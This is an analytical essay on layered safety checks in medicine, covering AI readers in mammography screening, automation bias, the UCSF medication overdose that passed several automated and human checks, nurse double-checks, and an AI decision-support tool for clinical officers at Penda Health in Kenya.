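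Nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers the readers have missed. Some appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. Others turn up at the next round, two or three years later. A study therefore needs years of follow-up to measure a miss rate, and even then some of the "missed" cancers may have been invisible on the earlier image. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag. The miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity.

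Computer-aided detection, which arrived in the early 2000s, marked suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists, using features that engineers had specified by hand. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, it produced many false marks, and a large analysis of community practice found that it did not improve accuracy and made some measures worse. The older software made 1.59 false marks per examination in one British trial, while a Google system that learned from examples makes 0.12 per examination in women without cancer.

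### An alert after the radiologist has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at twelve German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, used software from Vara, a company with staff on the research team. At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 of the women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

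The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's work list. It also selects the most suspicious 1.5% for what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist first reads these examinations without the software's help. If they judge one unsuspicious, an alert marks the area of concern, and they can change their decision or keep it.

Among the 260,739 women, 3,959 examinations crossed the safety-net threshold, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the other 1,156. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 541 were recalled, and 204 of those had cancer. That is 38% of these recalls, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

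Radiologists also caught cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, its safest category. Of the 154,891 such examinations in this group, radiologists sent 8,032 to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. The software missed at least these 20 cancers, because the count excludes any that both radiologists also missed.

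The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. The software also scored the control group's examinations, without showing radiologists the results. Among the 107,164 control examinations it scored as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the same category in the group using the software. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so this is weak evidence, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may exploit this bias to prevent needless recalls. If so, they probably prevent some useful recalls too.

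### Why 204 cancers is not the number saved by the alert

Some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues write "would have been missed otherwise" might have been found without the alert. The alert appears after one radiologist has judged the images normal, but a second radiologist reads them separately and can send the woman to the consensus conference alone. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women, only one of the two readers used the software. To know how many detections depended on the alert, we would have to exclude every case that the other reader had already flagged.

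Some of the 204 cancers would have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. Sixty-one were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which do not always become invasive. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she did not need.

Comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of what the software added. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same proportion of women. The difference was 1.0 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). In a group of this size, the lower end would mean fewer than 80 extra cancers and the upper end more than 400. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so nearly all of them could be extra catches, but the other reader might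 also have caught most of them anyway.

The adjustment matters a lot because the unadjusted rates were only 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom. This left the AI group with easier examinations and fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and give most weight to comparable examinations, accounting for who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. When they tested this method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring about the biases they knew of, but it doesn't rule out others, such as radiologists choosing a viewer after glancing at the images.

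The follow-up also has to show how many women developed cancer after radiologists rejected the safety net's alerts, which happened 1,156 times. That would indicate whether the radiologists were mostly right to reject the alerts or dismissed many cancers that the safety net had caught.

### One radiologist with AI instead of two radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, so radiologists could not choose which women got AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk and sent it to one or two radiologists, who could also see what it had marked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that AI support reduced reading work by 44.2%. Each woman's examination therefore had about 1.1 human readings on average instead of two, so for most women the AI replaced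 one of the two radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did so narrowly, since the upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

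Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI (6.4 compared with 5.0), while the interval rate was only 0.2 lower. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. How much the women gained therefore depends on whether the extra cancers would have grown. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is evidence against the extra cancers being mostly harmless, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

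MASAI is the best evidence that AI can take over most second readings without a measured loss. It is the only trial in Ciurescu and colleagues' review that randomised women, and it found 29% more cancers with AI. Non-randomised studies such as PRAIM together show a smaller increase of 22%, and Ciurescu and colleagues suspect that confounding has exaggerated the benefits in those studies. We can't tell from MASAI how much the remaining radiologist added to the AI, because the trial compared a radiologist and an AI with two radiologists, and no group of women had the AI alone.

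### Cancers that only one side finds

To measure how often people and AI miss the same cancers, researchers need them to judge separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15,356 women at six German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus conference, where the AI's marks were visible. The radiologists and the AI together found 115 cancers. Between them, the two radiologists flagged 105, including 13 that the AI missed, while the AI flagged 102, including 10 that both radiologists missed. An average single radiologist would have flagged about 88.

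The AI and the radiologists had partly different weaknesses. Of 14 lobular cancers, which often distort the tissue without forming a clear lump, the AI found 13 and the average radiologist found seven. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a general rule, but they are a reason to keep a human reader even where the AI catches more cancers overall.

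The 115 cancers exclude any that all three readers missed, so they make the layers look more complementary than they are. Even among these 115, the average radiologist missed four or five of the 13 cancers that the AI missed, or about 35%, compared with 24% of all 115. Lehnen and colleagues cite older German data in which screening found about 70% of cancers. If the two radiologists found the same share here, there were about 150 cancers, including 35 that all three readers missed. On that rough estimate, an average radiologist would miss about 80% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with about 40% of all cancers. The coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 for independent layers, would be about 2.

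The third reader also added false alarms. Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, or 149 more recalls for ten more cancers found. One radiologist paired with the AI, instead of with a second radiologist, would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers with about 704 recalls, close to the number for two radiologists. However, the gain over double reading could be due to chance, and the calculation relies on consensus decisions that the radiologists made with all three readings available.

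In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on a larger sample, the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including those that everyone missed at screening. The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers found between screenings (interval cancers) or at the next round. The AI's false-alarm rate was slightly higher, at 5.7% compared with 4.8%. The system flagged a quarter of the later interval cancers, but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those it flagged.

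Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The first reader and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had caught. One would hope for this result from layers that work differently. But the simulation stopped before arbitration, so it did not show how many of the 231 a panel of radiologists would have accepted.

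The same study showed how a change of equipment or population can alter how often an AI reader flags women at every site at once. Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at twelve London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, with a threshold based on images from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. In the older data, it had also flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model. The researchers had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. A drop in flags would be more dangerous, because it would create no extra work for anyone to notice, and missed cancers take years to appear.

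### Arbitration removes most of the early catches

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the missing step. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with that of Google's system. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. They could see the earlier opinions, any previous mammograms and, in the AI arm, the boxes the AI had drawn.

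The percentages below give the share of each group of women whom the arrangement flagged. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader was enough.

| Group of women | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | One reader and AI, before arbitration | One reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
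| Cancer found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the reader and AI together flagged about 70 more cancers than the two readers did. After arbitration, they were ahead by only nine, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the AI created many chances to find cancers up to three years earlier, but the arbitration panels rejected most of them.

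Arbitration also raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 women a needless recall. But it overruled the flags on about 117 cancers, or one for every 33 women spared. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped the women with those cancers, which the study could not measure.

The first row of the table shows how inconsistent arbitration can be. Two readers score 100% before arbitration by definition, because these are the cancers that the original screening caught. When new panels reviewed the same cases, they dismissed 7.4% of these cancers, and the AI played no part in those losses. Because arbitration comes last, a cancer that the panel dismisses is missed even if a reader or the AI flagged it earlier.

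### Why panels overruled correct flags

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round.

For cancers that the original screening had missed, the panels rejected the AI's correct flags about as often as its false alarms. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, about 105 women in all. The panels dismissed the flags for 80 of them, or roughly three quarters. They dismissed 74% of the AI's flags on women without cancer (2,307 of 3,124).

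That comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because the AI often flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the AI had put its boxes in the wrong place, and a panel that dismissed the flag after looking at healthy tissue was right about that tissue. For 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. For another 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere, which may have made the correct one less convincing. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another.

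Previous mammograms are another likely reason. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers but only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Google's system does not use earlier images, so a panel that saw the same harmless-looking patch in a mammogram from three years before had evidence that the AI lacked. Comparing images over time is one of the main advantages of a human reader, but it also misleads readers when a cancer grows slowly.

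The system showed the panels boxes without a score or a reason, so they could not tell a weak finding from a strong one. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI for this work before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve said it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits and usually harmless. Their wariness was understandable, because 93% of the cases they arbitrated had no cancer.

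Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, showing its confidence in each box, and telling readers how past cases turned out. Cases the AI flags with very high confidence could also go straight to recall without arbitration. Skipping arbitration would prevent arbitrators from dismissing correct flags, but it would also remove the check on a system whose flagging rate can double when conditions change.

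Replacing the second reader with AI still saved work. Human readings fell by 46%, after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every flag. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Since accuracy was about equal, the practical reason to use this arrangement is that it saves staff time.

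### Readers who follow a wrong suggestion

The London panels trusted the AI too little on some cancers, but radiologists often trust it too much in experiments where researchers plant errors in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

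When the suggested BI-RADS category was correct, readers at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced. Sánchez cautions that nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than with real systems, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced readers, but not how many cancers clinics miss as a result.

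An experiment by Taib and colleagues, published in July 2026, bears more directly on whether layers fail together, because it tested how people perform when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases with false-negative AI results and 14 with false positives. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on the experiment, adds that readers looked less often and for less time at cases where the AI had missed the cancer.

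This directly measures how a second layer can make the first one worse. The pair need not do worse than the person alone, however. Among the 115 cancers that Lehnen and colleagues found, the average radiologist missed about 24% and the AI missed 11%, so the tipping point (the person's solo miss rate divided by the machine's) is about 2. The pair would do worse than the radiologist alone only if it missed more than about twice as many cancers as the AI, and it cannot miss more than the AI does if the radiologist accepts every correct flag. Even a radiologist who relied entirely on the AI would catch more cancers than before, though they would not find any that the AI missed. This calculation assumes that radiologists accept every correct flag, which the London panels did not.

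Radiologists can learn from ordinary experience to distrust an AI's flags and to trust it when it flags nothing. In Kelly and colleagues' data, only about one in seven of the women flagged by the AI had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, while more than 99% of those it didn't flag had none. Both habits are therefore right on average, but they lead to missed cancers because they encourage radiologists to dismiss a correct flag on a faint sign of cancer and to hurry past an unflagged tumour.

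*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found no harm from AI when twelve radiologists read screening mammograms with and without it. Hall (2025) reported that with AI they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and an overall measure of accuracy rose by 4%, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors in their test, which makes the effect of a miss easier to measure, but their results are weak evidence of the average effect of using AI.

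### Readers who know they are checking a machine

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied whether people check a machine's work differently from a colleague's. Four French radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from an AI in about half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists in the rest. The second readers saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. In half of the cases, the researchers told them whether the marks came from a person or the AI.

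Second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of human first readers. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of second readers overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when they did not. Most of the extra corrections of the AI removed false alarms, but second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks.

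The second reader's scepticism did not make up for a weaker first reader. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. Adding a radiologist as second reader raised these to 85.2% and 79.5%. An average radiologist reading alone had a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 84.5%. The AI and a radiologist together therefore caught barely more cancers than one radiologist and raised more false alarms. Two radiologists together reached 90.7% and 83.6%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match human sensitivity, which left it with low specificity, and a different threshold or system could change the result.

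A visible first reading also protected poorly against shared misses in this study. First readers, whether AI or human, missed a cancer in 52 readings. The second reader found the cancer in only 20 of these, a conditional miss rate of 62%, although second readers missed just 12% of cancers overall. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 5. Some of these cancers were hard for everyone, and an unmarked image may also have made the second readers less watchful. To separate the two causes, the study would have needed the same readers to judge the same images without any marks, as Taib and colleagues' readers did.

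Training seems to help in some settings. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Wrong estimates cut the rate of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among junior trainees, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among senior ones. This looks more encouraging than Dratsch and colleagues' result, in which even very experienced radiologists often went wrong, but the trainees were reading descriptions that already named the important findings. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a senior trainee could see that they contradicted the text. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no such text to compare with the AI's estimate.

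Better displays are the other proposed remedy. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases where the researchers had made the AI wrong, and highlighting the image areas behind its output cut this to about 17%. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion. Highlighting also helps mainly when the AI has marked something, and gives the reader less to examine when the AI has missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), recommends adjusting the AI's threshold to account for the harm from its misses. With a lower threshold, the AI would miss fewer cancers but send more false alarms to the same overworked readers.

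An AI could instead warn readers when its own reading is unreliable, including when it has found nothing. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system of this type, with a sensitivity of 93%, that researchers presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. Sensitivity alone cannot show whether the warnings work. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on cancers the AI misses and see whether readers with the warnings find about as many as they do unaided.

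## Medical orders checked by software, pharmacists and nurses

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look at the mammogram, but hospital staff who check a medicine often have only the order to compare it with. That order came from an earlier layer, so if it is wrong, every later check can work as designed and the patient can still get the wrong dose.

This happened in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where a 16-year-old boy swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed the division of hospital medicine there, centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case. He says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that people had been waiting for a digital system to prevent such errors, but that the system was partly to blame for this one.

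### How one wrong unit passed six layers

The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the error began on the order screen. A pharmacist had told the doctor to change her original order to 160 mg. The ordering program accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept whichever unit the last entry had used. The doctor typed 160, meaning the total, and the program recorded 160 mg per kilogram. One tablet contains 160 mg, so the program correctly calculated 38½ tablets for a boy weighing 38½ kg, but nothing in it could show that the doctor had meant a total of 160 mg.

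In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), Wachter says that on paper the doctor would have written the number of tablets. This suggests that she would have noticed herself writing 38½.

The software raised alerts, but according to the same account the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all ignored them. A dose alert was the automatic check most likely to work here, because it compares the order with outside information, such as the drug's usual maximum dose. Its weakness was that staff saw so many alerts. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 drug-interaction alerts a month and that the monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produce 2.5 million, "so, people stop paying attention."

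The pharmacist who processed the order could see the dose and its unit. But the pharmacy had asked for 160, and the corrected order showed 160. Wachter thinks everyone saw the number they expected and overlooked the unit. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) summarises the hospital's own inquiry, which also found that the small satellite pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions.

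The order then went to a dispensing robot. When the robotic pharmacy opened, UCSF (2011) announced that it had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. The robot makes an error when the package differs from the order, so dispensing the 38½ tablets as ordered did not count as one. Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon who blogs under that name, thinks a pharmacist counting out the tablets by hand 20 years earlier would probably have questioned them. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. Counting by hand gave a person another chance to notice the size of the dose. Nobody had thought of it as a safety check, but the hospital lost that chance when it automated the counting.

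The nurse had the best evidence of anyone, because she could see the tablets, which filled half a cup. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She was also covering a ward she didn't know. When she scanned the bar code on the first tablet, the system confirmed the dose, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so the number may not have surprised him.

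The scan only repeated the order, though it looked like an independent check. If it reassured a nurse who would otherwise have asked a colleague, it was worse than no check. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

Staff discovered the error only when the boy complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling that left him numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. His symptoms were the first evidence of the error that did not come from the order itself and that nobody explained away.

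### What a bar-code scan can catch

The wrong order was a common cause of failure for the robot and the scanner, so more machines of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that, out of 1,000 medication errors, 400 are in the order and 600 happen later, when someone picks the wrong drug or goes to the wrong patient. A scanner that catches 99% of the later errors stops 594 but misses the other 6 and all 400 errors in the order. A second scanner, even one that fails independently on the later errors, catches nearly all of the remaining 6 and none of the 400. The miss rate falls only from 40.6% to 40.0%. Multiplying the two scanners' miss rates would wrongly predict 16.5%.

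Scanning is still worthwhile for the 600. UCSF's announcement refers to studies in which bar codes and computerised ordering helped reduce errors, and Wachter told GBH that he would not go to a hospital without bar codes and electronic records.

A scanner or an alert protects patients only if staff don't bypass it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 583 reports of medication errors involving overrides in 2013 and 2014. Automated dispensing cabinets featured in 449 of them, computerised ordering in 48 and bar-code devices in 44. The counts include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show how often staff override each device or which is safest.

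Some overrides are dangerous. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site, summarises a study in which investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert. They found that overrides were linked to dosing errors, and that many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to remove some useless alerts.

PSQH's *Case study* describes a death at DeKalb Medical, an American hospital. A doctor ordered 100 mg of the drug amlodipine, repeating an error that another physician had left in the patient's file. The software warned the pharmacist that the dose was unsafe, but the pharmacist let it through. As at UCSF, a person overrode a correct alert. The pharmacy director later told inspectors that pharmacists may override alerts by mistake because they get so many false alarms. Removing useless alerts is better than adding another, provided someone checks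 which errors the removed alerts used to catch.

### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In an independent double check, the nurses judge separately, while in a "primed" check the second nurse only confirms the first one's answer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the practice, notes that a signature in the record doesn't show which kind of check took place. According to the review, nurses skip the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that it is unnecessary.

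In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but hardly ever independently. The required checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors.

In simulations, double checks failed both because people skipped items and because they checked the right step but missed the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs could still be corrected when the nurses did their double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not see the mistake, so a more complete checklist would have helped with at most the other 15. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted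 errors, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

Results from real wards are slightly better. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but it takes about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered did not establish whether the checks were independent, so they can't show whether independent checks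 work.

At UCSF, an independent check by a second nurse would not have been enough to catch the error. She would have read the same dose on the same screen, and the tablets would have matched the order. She could have helped only by questioning the order itself, which the first nurse had already begun to do.

### An AI check on the clinician's decisions

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the notes from a visit to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for gaps and errors in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. The officer always makes the final decision.

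In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how Penda changed when its decision support tool runs. Officers had to request advice from the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever an officer moves on from an important field in the record. Penda had considered running it only when the patient went on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract.

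At first, red alerts appeared too often when details of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how officers worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, remained a reason for a red alert. The designers also stopped a loop in which acknowledging one alert set off another on a section the officer had not finished. They added the green tick because officers were waiting in case an alert was coming.

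For the study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Officers with the tool handled 20,589 visits and those without it 18,990. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, after a month for officers to get used to the tool, officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They made one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, by the raters' standards, about 49% of visits with the tool still contained a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it.

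The ratings are a rough measure, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. The physicians also judged the written record, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper together. Like the MASAI breast-screening trial, the study had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show complementarity.

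How officers responded to alerts made a large difference. In the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. In the control group, the tool recorded alerts without showing them. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers and showed them how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

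Officers also began to make fewer mistakes before the tool responded. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the control group. This is the opposite of the shirking that Sagan feared, although officers may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

A green tick did not reliably mean that part of a visit was free of errors. The table shows how often physicians found an error, grouped by the tool's final response for that part of the visit. It includes the control group, whose officers could not see the response.

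| Final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours sorted visits by risk for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Korom and colleagues do not compare the two groups on green visits alone. That comparison would help to show whether the tick made officers less careful, as happened to the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study when the AI flagged nothing.

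### The randomised trial

A larger question is whether fewer errors on paper make patients healthier. In follow-up calls by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a trial that randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool.

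Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Its results rule out a dramatic benefit within two weeks, but a small one is still possible.

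Expert physicians again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher. But the trial found no difference in several specific decisions, including whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. The higher ratings of the officers' notes are therefore weak evidence that patients got better treatment.

The recent trial also measured how clinicians responded to alerts. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the officer had followed the advice to some extent, so counting only outright overrides would miss most of the unjustified decisions. Unlike officers in the earlier study, those in the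 trial had no extra incentive to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. False alarms cannot be the main reason officers ignored these alerts, since the experts considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to any degree in only 42 of the 1,000.

### Checking against the order or against the patient

AI Consult checks whether an order makes sense for a patient's symptoms, so it can find an error in the order itself, while a bar-code scan checks only whether the medicine matches the order. At UCSF, a check like AI Consult's could have compared the 38½ tablets with the boy's weight and the reason for the drug. But it would still have produced an alert, which busy staff could have dismissed like the others.

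AI Consult, however, can use only what is in the patient's record. There were twelve reports of harm or possible harm during the 2025 study. In six, the tool issued a useful warning, or would have if the officer had had access to it. In three, it had the record but didn't suggest anything safer; one of these patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last three, the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient left too soon. If an officer doesn't ask about a symptom, the notes won't include it, and the tool will miss it too.

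An alert can get around this by sending the clinician back to the patient. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The heart rate was already in the record, but the sound was new evidence.

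AI Consult's broader check is harder to get right than a bar code scan because a judgement about treatment needs a threshold, whereas a bar code either matches or doesn't. Penda spent months adjusting its threshold. Scanning is still better for catching the wrong tablet or the wrong patient, which AI Consult cannot detect from the notes.

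## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot as a backup

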